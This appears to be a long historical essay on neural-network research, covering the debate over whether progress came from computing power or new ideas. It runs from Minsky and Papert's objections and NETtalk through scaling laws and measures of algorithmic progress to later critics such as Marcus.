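The larger networks took more computation to train. Yves Chauvin, a student in the San Diego laboratory, found that a network with two hidden units learned XOR in about 245 presentations, and one with 32 learned it in about 120. An ordinary computer does roughly 16 times as much work per presentation for the bigger network, so the total work rose about eightfold.

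The symmetry network gave Minsky and Papert an example for their objection about weights. In the solution that backpropagation found, the weights are in the ratio 1:2:4, and the largest doubles with each extra pair of inputs. With 40 inputs, the largest weight would be 524,288 times the smallest. The task itself doesn't require such large weights. A designer can give each mirror pair two hidden units, one that fires when only the left input is on and one that fires when only the right input is on, and have the output fire when no hidden unit does. With 40 inputs this takes 40 hidden units, and no weight is larger than 1. The exponential weights came from using only two hidden units. The 1986 experiments didn't show whether training a larger network would find the solution with small weights.

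Minsky and Papert expected sampling noise to hide the signal in large problems. They pointed out that the symmetry network went through all 64 patterns before each change of its weights, which gave it the exact slope. Nobody can go through every possible pattern for an image with 400 points, so the trainer has to estimate the slope from a sample. The error of the estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. If the slope is a thousand times smaller than the typical variation between examples, the trainer needs about a million examples to detect it.

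This objection is serious for parity, because the slope becomes tiny as the number of relevant inputs grows. NETtalk suggests that English spelling is different. Sejnowski and Rosenberg changed the weights after every word, using only a few letters. They averaged the slopes over recent letters to reduce the noise, and the error kept falling.

The objection that mattered most for the charge was that results on toy problems would not carry over to large networks. Papert summed it up by saying the new theories might rest on quicksand, since nobody had shown by analysis that performance would hold up at a realistic size. Rumelhart answered that in practice the computation needed for training had grown about linearly with the size of the problem.

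The published runs allow a rough check of how training computation grew with network size, if computation is estimated as the number of weights times the number of patterns shown. From XOR to four-input parity, the network became 3.6 times as large and the computation rose 72-fold, which is faster than linear growth. NETtalk had 745 times as many weights as the parity network. With 80 hidden units, it reached 95 per cent accuracy on the 1,000 common words after 55 passes. At five letters a word, that is about 275,000 letters, six times as many patterns as parity had needed. The computation therefore rose about 4,500-fold, which is faster than linear but far slower than the exponential growth a critic might have predicted from parity. The comparison somewhat favours NETtalk, because it still made errors when training stopped.

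The results on toy problems didn't carry over to larger tasks, but in NETtalk's case the larger task was easier for its size than the toy problems. XOR and parity were famous because Minsky and Papert had shown them to be hard for perceptrons, and in parity changing any single input always changes the answer. Connectionists chose these problems to show that their networks could solve what perceptrons could not, and they were a poor guide to how fast networks would learn to read aloud.

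### Papert's case against the technical story

Papert set out a broader argument in his essay *One AI or Many?*, which the website Daily Papert reproduces. He called the XOR network Exor and asked whether needing 2,232 repetitions for such a trivial task should count as smart or stupid. He admitted that the question is hard to answer fairly. A short flight is still a flight, so critics who dismissed the Wright brothers' hop on a beach were wrong, but in English a little intelligence is called stupidity. He proposed studying the task instead of judging the machine, by asking why XOR takes 2,232 repetitions and which tasks would take more or fewer.

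The gap between parity and NETtalk shows why this was a good question. Papert thought connectionists and symbolic researchers both avoided the question because each camp was looking for a single mechanism behind all intelligence. He compared them to someone who tries to explain a tiger's stripes from the origin of life. Even a complete account of the common mechanism would not explain the differences between tasks.

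Papert also gave XOR as a small example of how storing everything in the same weights makes learning harder. A network can easily learn to output yes for "one, zero" alone or for "zero, one" alone, but learning both together is much harder. *Perceptrons* had shown that for some pairs of tasks this added difficulty has no limit. Papert wanted connectionists to assume that every new network might have this problem until they had proved otherwise. Almost nothing in engineering would meet that standard, and symbolic AI certainly wouldn't have.

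Papert also rejected the usual explanation of the revival. It held that networks had failed in the 1960s because computers were too weak and nobody knew how to train anything but the simplest designs, and that powerful parallel computers and new learning methods had now solved both problems. "I don't believe it," Papert wrote. He argued that the influential demonstrations all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". In his view, supercomputers mattered to connectionism mainly as an image in the public mind. He attributed the rest of its appeal to the prestige of biology and a general turn away from hard-edged rationalism.

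As Minsky remembered it, the critics of the 1960s had complained that connectionists wanted bigger machines. Oddly, in 1988 one of those critics was saying that they had not needed them at all.

### Could a computer of the 1960s have trained NETtalk?

Papert's claim is easy to accept for XOR and much less obvious for NETtalk. The IBM 7090, which Stafford had used for his experiments in 1963, makes a suitable test. The estimate needs these assumptions:

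- The 7090 does 100,000 arithmetic operations a second and has a main memory of 32,768 words of 36 bits each.
- Each weight costs six operations per letter: a multiplication and an addition to compute the output, two more to pass the error back, and two to change the weight. This is too many for the first layer, where no error has to go back any further.
- Training consists of 55 passes through 1,000 words of five letters, or 275,000 letters.

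Multiplying 275,000 letters by 18,629 weights and six operations gives about 31 billion operations. At 100,000 operations a second, this takes about 85 hours, or three and a half days.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported that their VAX 11/780 processed about two letters a second when training a network with 10,000 weights, and that training took a few days. At the same six operations per weight for each letter, the VAX performed 120,000 operations a second, hardly more than the figure assumed for the 7090. In raw arithmetic, then, the machine that trained NETtalk was about as fast as the 7090, which IBM had been delivering since 1959.

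The assumed speed may be too high, since a real program also spends time fetching numbers from memory and keeping count. If this cut the useful speed to a third, the run would take nearly 11 days. But only seven of the 203 input units are on at a time, and a programmer could have avoided more than four fifths of the work by skipping the others and leaving out smoothing.

Memory is tighter. The weights fit, but the smoothing that Sejnowski and Rosenberg used needs a second number for each weight, which brings the total to 37,258 words of memory, more than the machine had. Packing two 18-bit numbers into each word would have been awkward but possible, and would have left about 14,000 words of memory for the program and the 1,000 training words. The finished network needs only about four bits per weight.

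The larger experiment, with 120 hidden units and five passes through the whole dictionary, would take about 117 billion operations if the average word has seven letters. The 7090 would need two weeks at full speed, with the dictionary on magnetic tape. A CDC 6600, a much faster computer introduced in 1964, would have taken about 33 hours at an assumed million operations a second. The 55 passes through common words would have taken it less than nine hours.

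By the same arithmetic, XOR would have taken the 7090 about a second, parity and symmetry a minute or two each, and the family trees an hour and a half, plus a little more time for computing the S-shaped curve. Papert was right about these by a wide margin. Whether he was right about NETtalk depends on what "with ease" means, since it would have needed exclusive use of one of the most expensive computers in the world for several days.

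His argument is weaker on expense. If an hour on the 7090 cost $400, the shorter run would have cost about $34,000, most of the $40,000 or $50,000 that Denicoff recalled ONR could offer a project. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also did more than one run. They tried different numbers of hidden units and windows of three to eleven letters, added a second hidden layer, and damaged trained networks and retrained them. Even so, they wrote that their computing resources had limited them to small networks. Somebody still looking for the right training rule in 1965 would also have needed many runs, most of which would have failed.

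The machines were good enough for a single demonstration, though. If, as Papert said, anyone could have done these experiments in 1970, and nobody published them, something other than hardware was missing. Rosen, Nilsson and Widrow all said that they didn't know how to train the hidden layer. Papert's cultural explanation may account for the magazine articles and the crowded conferences, but it doesn't explain how a network could learn parity. Although he was arguing that the importance of new mechanisms was exaggerated, his remark about 1970 is good evidence that backpropagation was the new idea the field had needed.

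The 1960s critics had a fairly good case. A sponsor who refused to fund a giant perceptron for Rosenblatt in 1965 because the field needed a method more than a machine would have been right. But after 1986 it was false to say that connectionists had no new ideas, and critics were left with only the prediction that connectionist networks would not scale.

Papert gave a reason to be careful with such predictions. He and Minsky knew perceptrons extremely well, yet they sometimes took years to prove one of their hunches or to find that it was badly wrong. He was surprised by people who felt sure what a computer or a neural network could not do. He didn't apply this caution to the 1969 judgment, also a hunch, that networks with many layers were probably sterile.

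### The second loss of interest

By the end of the 1980s the field was attracting a lot of money and students. Pennisi's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported that popular courses were turning people away and that a study for DARPA had suggested spending more than $400 million on the field over eight years. Some insiders were uneasy. In Heppenheimer's *Neural Net Scientists Take Long View*, Yaser Abu-Mostafa of the California Institute of Technology said that there was a lot of hype and that the real problem was getting networks to generalise. Neural-network computers had so far connected about 100 elements, and an investor in one new company admitted that "we might be too early".

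Liu dates a second decline to the years from about 1990 to 2010 and finds it stranger than the first, because it involved no famous book or public quarrel. The field still had backpropagation, and the main thing it lacked was success on tasks much larger than NETtalk.

Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google, described in a 2021 interview how he gave up on neural networks. Liu quotes him as saying that Geoffrey Hinton came to Berkeley in about 1981 and talked about them, and that Norvig and his fellow graduate students then built one. It learned XOR, then something a little harder. When they gave it their first real problem, it ran overnight without converging. They let it run for another day, then went back to knowledge-based systems. The date is too early for the 1985 version of backpropagation, so either Norvig misremembered the year or the students used some other method.

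Even the successes did little to improve the field's reputation. Neural networks read handwritten digits better than the alternatives, but in about 2003 the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller reportedly said that the best handwriting systems, though neural networks, were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. Norvig remembered researchers discussing what to change for the sake of "sample number 347". An outsider could hardly judge from a system tuned this way whether the same approach would work on photographs or speech.

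Networks with many layers were hard to train because backpropagation multiplies the signal by the slope of the S-shaped curve at every layer, and that slope is never more than a quarter. Unless large weights make up for it, the signal ten layers back is less than a millionth of what it was at the output. The early layers then hardly learn, and a computer ten times as fast barely changes that. The ideas of 1986 were enough for networks with one or two hidden layers, but deeper networks needed further ideas.

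Norvig thinks computing power made the biggest difference. He counts the changes in method, including replacing the old curve with a different one, among the "small things", and he guesses that his student network would have converged in about five seconds on a modern computer. If it had failed just as quickly, he and his friends could have tried a few hundred other settings that afternoon, and they would have had some way of telling whether the problem was the computer, the method or a mistake in their program.

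## Measuring how much came from computing power and how much from ideas

Researchers can test Norvig's guess that faster computers made the biggest difference by training old kinds of network on new machines, and new kinds with no more arithmetic than the old machines could supply, and seeing how far each falls short. Since 2020 several groups have done this or tried to work out the answer from published results. They estimate how much less compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) a given result needs because of better methods, and compare that reduction with the growth in compute itself.

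### Old ideas on graphics processors

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, later known as AlexNet, in a yearly contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. The Toronto entry missed 15.3 per cent of the time and the runner-up 26.2 per cent.

Much of AlexNet's design was more than 20 years old. The network learned by backpropagation, and its early layers shared weights across the image, as Fukushima's network had in 1980. By 1989, Yann LeCun had combined the two to read handwritten digits. The biggest change was size. A digit reader that LeCun's group published in 1998 had about 60,000 weights, and AlexNet had 60 million. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors, video-game chips that do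 many multiplications at once.

AlexNet did include newer ideas. Each hidden unit output its weighted sum if the sum was positive and 0 otherwise. This function has a slope of 1 whenever the sum is positive, so the training signal doesn't shrink at every layer as it did with the S-shaped curve. In a test, a smaller network with these units reached the same error about six times as fast as one with S-shaped units. AlexNet also switched off a random half of the units in two of its layers at each training step, which made it less likely to memorise the training images.

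Training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 15 million times as many as the shorter NETtalk run, and would have taken more than 120,000 years on the computer that trained NETtalk. If the sixfold speed-up also held for the full network, training with the old units would have taken about a month instead of less than a week. On that comparison, the hardware mattered far more than the new units. But Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks using the old units, which is believable because a group that waits a month for each result can't try many designs. They also wrote that their results would improve with nothing more than faster graphics processors and bigger datasets, which is very close to what the critics of the 1960s had accused connectionists of believing.

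### What a tenfold rise in compute buys

By 2020 researchers could estimate how much language models would improve with size. These models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.7 and 10 per cent gives 2.3. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over a whole test text.

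Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell along a smooth curve as they added weights, text or compute, in some cases over more than a ten-million-fold range. Ten times more compute, allocated efficiently, cut the loss by about 11 per cent. Within wide limits, making a network deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference. No other result supports the belief in size so strongly, although the curves described transformers, a design then only three years old.

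Later researchers usually add a floor to the curve:

L(C) = E + kC⁻ᵃ

C is the training compute and L is the loss. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants k and a come from fitting the curve to trained models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) set E at 1.9 and measured an exponent a of 0.093 in experiments with small transformers.

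Suppose a model on this curve has a loss of 2.9, which is 1.0 above the floor. Ten times the compute multiplies the part above the floor by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, so the loss falls to 2.71. The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric average) rises from 5.5 to 6.7 per cent. Another tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 2.55, a smaller improvement. Halving the part above the floor takes about 1,700 times the original compute. A DeepMind study of 2022 found an exponent of 0.154 with different text and a different way of dividing it into tokens, and with that exponent halving takes about 90 times the compute. The improvement is therefore predictable within one set of experiments, but the rate at which compute reduces loss is not the same in all of them.

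The DeepMind study, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, also separated two ways of spending compute. With N weights and D tokens of training text, they fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Training a network with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations. A fixed amount of computation can therefore train a large network on little text or a smaller one on more, and DeepMind had done both.

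| Model | Weights | Tokens | Compute | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and did better on a wide range of tests. Kaplan's group had advised putting most of any extra compute into bigger networks, but Hoffmann's group found that the number of weights and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. This new idea took little extra computing power to apply, but Hoffmann's group had to train more than 400 models to find it.

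### Holding the result fixed

A scaling law describes how one method's performance changes with more compute. Researchers can measure improvement in the methods themselves by tracking how much compute it takes to reach the same result in successive years.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much new ideas had reduced the computing power needed for image recognition. They trained later networks until each one matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations this took. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. They estimated that the usual improvement in chips would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period, so on this task ideas had advanced faster than hardware.

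The comparison counts only ideas that let a network match AlexNet's accuracy with less computation. It excludes an idea that let a much larger network reach a much higher accuracy, unless the idea also helps at AlexNet's level.

Language models are harder to compare because published models seldom have exactly the same loss. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues therefore fitted equations to results from hundreds of models, relating performance to training resources and date, for Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. As Gundlach and colleagues report the figures, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient while compute grew by a factor of ten million. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for a little over 60 per cent of the combined growth.

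That percentage is less exact than it looks. Epoch AI tried dozens of versions of the equations and found that a wide range of rates fit the data. The analysis also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any one time. If the laboratories with the biggest computers also had the best methods, some of the progress attributed to computing power actually came from the methods. Other patterns could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower, and a member of the study's own team called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

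The same essay includes a simpler comparison that doesn't depend on equations. The open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does substantially better on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Bigger computers can't explain that difference, so either the methods or the training text must have improved.

### Taking the ideas out again

Researchers can also measure what an innovation contributed by removing it from a modern network, retraining, and seeing how much more compute the network needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this with the components of a small transformer and found that most of them reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

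The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains should have made the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order and carries a running memory. With all of them in place, it was 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for changes that the group hadn't tested, such as better data, the total was under 100, far below 22,000.

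Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the size of the experiments. They trained LSTMs and transformers with up to 20 or 30 million weights and found that the transformers' loss fell more steeply as compute increased. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The saving grows with compute when the new method has a larger exponent than the old one. If the part of the loss above the floor falls as C⁻ᵃ with the old method and as C⁻ᵇ with the new one, then the new method reduces the compute needed to match the old method's loss at compute C by a factor proportional to C^(1 − a/b). When b is a third larger than a, this factor rises 1.8 times for every tenfold increase in C. When the exponents are equal, the factor is the same at every scale. Removing the improvements made to transformers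 since 2017 hardly changed the exponent, so those improvements gave about the same saving at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the computing budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to the transformers of 2020 cut the computation needed by a factor of 352, and Hoffmann's method of balancing the number of weights against the amount of text cut it by another factor of 3.7. The other changes they included contributed a factor of 2.6. Together these cut the computation by a factor of about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88 per cent of that reduction on a logarithmic scale.

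This is a long extrapolation. The largest runs used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute at which the group quotes its results, and over that range a small error in an exponent can produce a large error in the result. The group also admits that LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning, since nobody has spent years learning how to scale them. Still, the direction of the result has some independent support. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes innovations that depend on compute from those that don't, and puts the transformer's advantage at 20 to 50 times at about 10¹⁹ operations.

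### Why the shares don't add up

If an idea saves more compute on a bigger computer, its share of the credit depends on whether the idea or the computer is counted first. Suppose that switching from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 8 on a small computer and 350 on one a million times larger, round numbers close to those above. Together, the two changes are equivalent to giving an LSTM 350 million times as much compute. A historian who counts the bigger computer first credits it with a factor of a million and the transformer with 350. One who counts the transformer first credits it with 8 and the computer with about 44 million. The experiments give no reason to prefer either order.

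The choice of baseline matters just as much. Many recent transformers use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63 per cent a year as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues assume they always need half the compute of an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. A chart that used the LSTM as its baseline would show rapid algorithmic progress even in years without new ideas.

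The result also depends on how large a computer the researcher has. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at about 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they allow for a decade of better chips.

Measuring more often makes the problem smaller. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures. A company uses 10²⁵ operations to train a model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ to train a better one in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods seem to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. If the company also tries the new methods at 10²⁵ operations, it might find a factor of 2.5 there. The two estimates differ modestly over one year and a threefold rise in compute, but the difference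 becomes very large over a decade and a ten-million-fold rise.

The most awkward consequence for the charge is that a small test can fail to reveal a good idea. A sponsor who refuses to pay for larger machines until someone has a better idea may be withholding what people need to recognise one. This doesn't justify every request for hardware, since backpropagation proved its worth on networks small enough for a 1960s computer.

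### Better text

Some of what these studies count as algorithmic progress probably comes from better training data. Millidge (2025) argued this from experience in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and acknowledged that the essay had no detailed evidence. Patel and Han (2026) provided evidence in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They collected a published training recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, so that a 2019 network could learn from 2025 text and a 2025 network from 2019 text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

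At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better network design and training over the same period cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. The 2019 data was about nine billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025 the collections drew on the whole web, and their makers had trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model.

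Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on network design hardly mattered. They think its main value was letting people use more compute at all. Very large training runs break down in many ways, and much of the research on network design has gone into preventing that. Measurements of savings at a fixed, small budget can't detect this benefit. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because large ones have spare capacity.

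Outputs from other models are a particularly effective kind of training data. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from the outputs of a larger model called BERT and kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. But that 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from. Efficiency gains of this kind therefore depend partly on compute that others have already used.

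This may be one reason estimates are so high for models that catch up with earlier ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least computing power, and finds that the amount needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

| Estimate | Years | What stays fixed | Compute saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
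| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI | 2012–2023 | Performance at predicting text | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, at the budgets of leading models | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han, both gains combined | 2019–2025 | Benchmark score, small models | 1.9 times |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 2023–2025 | Capability score, cheapest model to reach it | 16 to 60 times |

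The first four rows measure different things, so their similarity may be partly luck. The saving is well above one in every row, which is enough to reject the claim that the field had nothing but bigger computers, but not to determine how much of the progress came from computing power and how much from ideas.

### The loss figures of November 2026

Companies rarely publish the loss of their leading models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Each model was tested after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The tests used a fixed sample of OpenAI's own computer code that it had kept out of training.

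Two days later the evaluation group METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A standard scaling law doesn't predict this. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same fraction, so the yearly fall gets smaller. To make the loss fall seven times as fast through compute alone, the yearly growth factor would have to be raised to the seventh power. For leading models that factor has been about 4.1, and 4.1⁷ is nearly 20,000, far more than anyone increased training compute in 2026.

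New ideas may explain less of the improvement than they seem to, because the calculation assumes that OpenAI's pretraining compute was growing normally before 2026, and it may not have been. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. If so, 0.022 a year was the rate of a stalled programme, and the later rate, seven times as high, is partly a recovery. The published figures don't rule this out.

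Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods or data. The figures do show that pretraining was still improving in 2026, contrary to critics who said scaling had failed.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If a new scheme cuts the same file into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, each token carries more information, and the loss per token rises by 11 per cent even though the model predicts the file equally well. Such a change, if uncorrected, could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early line too flat, but it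 wouldn't make the loss fall in 2026. The test text is also a limitation, because a company can lower its loss on code by training on more code.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Replying to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this second stage. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve alongside the reply. Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in ability. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.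 Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss has improved about half as fast as the capability of the best open models overall, according to Ivanov in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*.

Training models to reason is clearly an idea, and the loss figures don't reflect it at all. It also uses a lot of compute, since a reasoning model writes out many steps before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at a substantially higher cost per answer.

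### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

Pachocki begins his post by saying that most AI techniques are ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from something much simpler, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had made a more general argument in March 2019 in a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson".

Sutton argued that researchers treat their computers as fixed because a project lasts only a few years, so they try to improve a program by building in what they know about the problem. This works at first, and it is satisfying. Over a longer period, though, computing becomes far cheaper, and a general method that can use the extra power overtakes the program built on human knowledge. Sutton gave the examples of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and named search and learning as two methods that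 keep improving with more computing. The lesson is bitter for experts because it implies that the effort they put into building in their knowledge was mostly wasted.

On Sutton's view, the connectionists who asked for bigger machines had a sound instinct. But he was still recommending a particular kind of idea. Rosenblatt's perceptron with fixed random detectors was also a general method, yet more computing improved it very little.

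Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, replied within a week in "A Better Lesson". He argued that human ingenuity had moved into the design of networks and the preparation of data. His main example was the kind of network AlexNet made famous. Its designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and they built this in by using the same weights across the whole picture. A network that had to learn this from examples would need far more computing. Brooks also complained that the networks needed too many examples and too much power, and he doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. He wanted to judge a method by all the resources it used, including human work.

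In 2020 a group at Google cut images into patches and gave them to a transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of pictures than a network with shared weights. After training on the roughly one million images of the ImageNet contest, the transformer did slightly worse than comparable networks with shared weights. After training on 300 million images, it did better. Learning could therefore replace the built-in knowledge, as Sutton would expect, but it needed several hundred times as many pictures, which is what Brooks would expect.

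The later measurements divide in much the same way. The transformer and Hoffmann's rule fit Sutton's account very well, because both were general ideas whose value grew with the amount of computing. Patel and Han's factor of 12 from data fits Brooks's account. Sutton and Brooks could still argue about who deserves the credit for that gain, because the best collections of 2025 used trained classifiers to choose the text, and people had to decide what those classifiers should look for.

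## Later versions of the charge, checked against what happened

Sutton and Brooks disagreed about why neural networks had succeeded. Other critics had doubted much earlier that the networks would succeed, or had dismissed each success as it came. Their claims can now be compared with the results.

The critics' statements mix claims about tasks, returns and method. On tasks, critics say that networks won't be able to do some particular thing, or not for a long time. On returns, they say that making networks bigger will soon stop helping. On method, they say that networks have no real understanding, or that building them is brute force rather than science, however well they work. Results can refute the claims about tasks and returns, but not those about method, which already allow for good results.

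### Minsky and Scaruffi on the shortage of ideas

In July 2006 researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark 50 years since the summer project that gave artificial intelligence its name. Minsky, who had attended the original project, said that too many people in AI did what was popular and published only their successes. He said progress would need a few bright researchers who followed their own good ideas instead of their advisers', and he regretted that so many students preferred to start companies or go into law.

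Minsky was giving advice more than making a prediction, and he wasn't aiming it at neural networks, which were out of fashion themselves. A major advance by people who followed the crowd would have counted against his advice, but the next major advance came from people who hadn't. Simon Osindero spoke at the same meeting about more powerful networks, which he was developing with Hinton, and six years later Hinton and two students built AlexNet. So the researchers who best fitted Minsky's description were connectionists. His advice fits the years after 2012 less well, because most of the field then worked on one popular approach and progress was very fast.

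Piero Scaruffi, who writes about AI and cognitive science, made a complaint much closer to the original charge. In June 2012 a team from Google and Stanford announced a network with more than a billion connections that had used 16,000 processors to learn to recognise cats from millions of YouTube videos. In *Artificial Intelligence and Brute Force*, Scaruffi called it "just brute force with little or no sophistication". He wrote that the field had produced almost no new concepts in two decades. He also wondered whether slow computers had helped the researchers of the 1960s by forcing them to come up with creative models instead of letting a machine crunch numbers.

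Scaruffi's own essay contradicts the claim about new concepts. Its closing history of the field includes Hinton's deep belief networks of 2006, a way of training a network one layer at a time, which Scaruffi credits with relaunching the subject. He also overstated the scale of the effort when he wrote that 16,000 computers had taken a few years to recognise a cat. The training took three days on 1,000 machines. AlexNet, the network that transformed the field that autumn, ran on two graphics processors.

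Scaruffi was right that the basic method was old. MIT Technology Review later told the same history as a triumph, in which computers finally became powerful enough, after 26 years, for backpropagation to succeed. His idea about slow computers is much weaker, because the groups at Stanford and SRI had very slow computers and badly wanted a way to train hidden layers, but didn't find one.

### Tasks that Marcus expected to be hard

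Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, has criticised neural networks more often and more specifically than anyone else. He published his first assessment of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, in *The New Yorker* on 25 November 2012, a few weeks after AlexNet's victory. He called it important work with immediate uses, but only part of what an intelligent machine would need. He wrote that it had no way to represent causal relationships, such as those between diseases and symptoms, had no obvious way to perform logical inferences, and was likely to have trouble with abstract ideas like "sibling".

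Marcus reprinted the passage in Nautilus in December 2018 and wrote that he stood by it. *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (pbokelly, 2012) had copied part of the original text two days after it appeared. The original gave Watson, the IBM program that had beaten people at the quiz show *Jeopardy*, as an example of the more complicated systems Marcus preferred, but the reprint replaced the example with an ellipsis. By 2022 Marcus was writing that Watson, once pitched as a revolution in medicine, had been "sold for parts".

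Marcus's wording in 2012 was cautious, and for several years he was right. Neural networks remained weak at logical reasoning long after they had become good at recognising images and speech. In the 2018 essay he went further, calling deep learning "the wrong tool for the job of cognition writ large" and saying it had no obvious way to take in basic facts such as "dogs have noses". He suggested that people who wanted a machine that learned by reading Wikipedia should consider starting with one designed to hold that kind of knowledge, which to him meant using symbols. Less than two years later OpenAI released GPT-3, which had learned a very large number of such facts by predicting the next token of ordinary text, including Wikipedia. This is one of the clearest mistakes in the record, because Marcus had named both the kind of fact and the source.

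Marcus also collected failures of particular models. His Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) described giving GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. In May of that year, his *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3* cited a study in which even an enormous network got no more than 80 per cent of simple three-digit arithmetic problems right. Kahn's *Generative A.I. is fun. Just don't assume it will lead to AGI* (2022) reported that Marcus discussed DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, at a conference in Lisbon that November. He said that when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, DALL-E was almost as likely to draw them side by side or the wrong way round as to draw them correctly.

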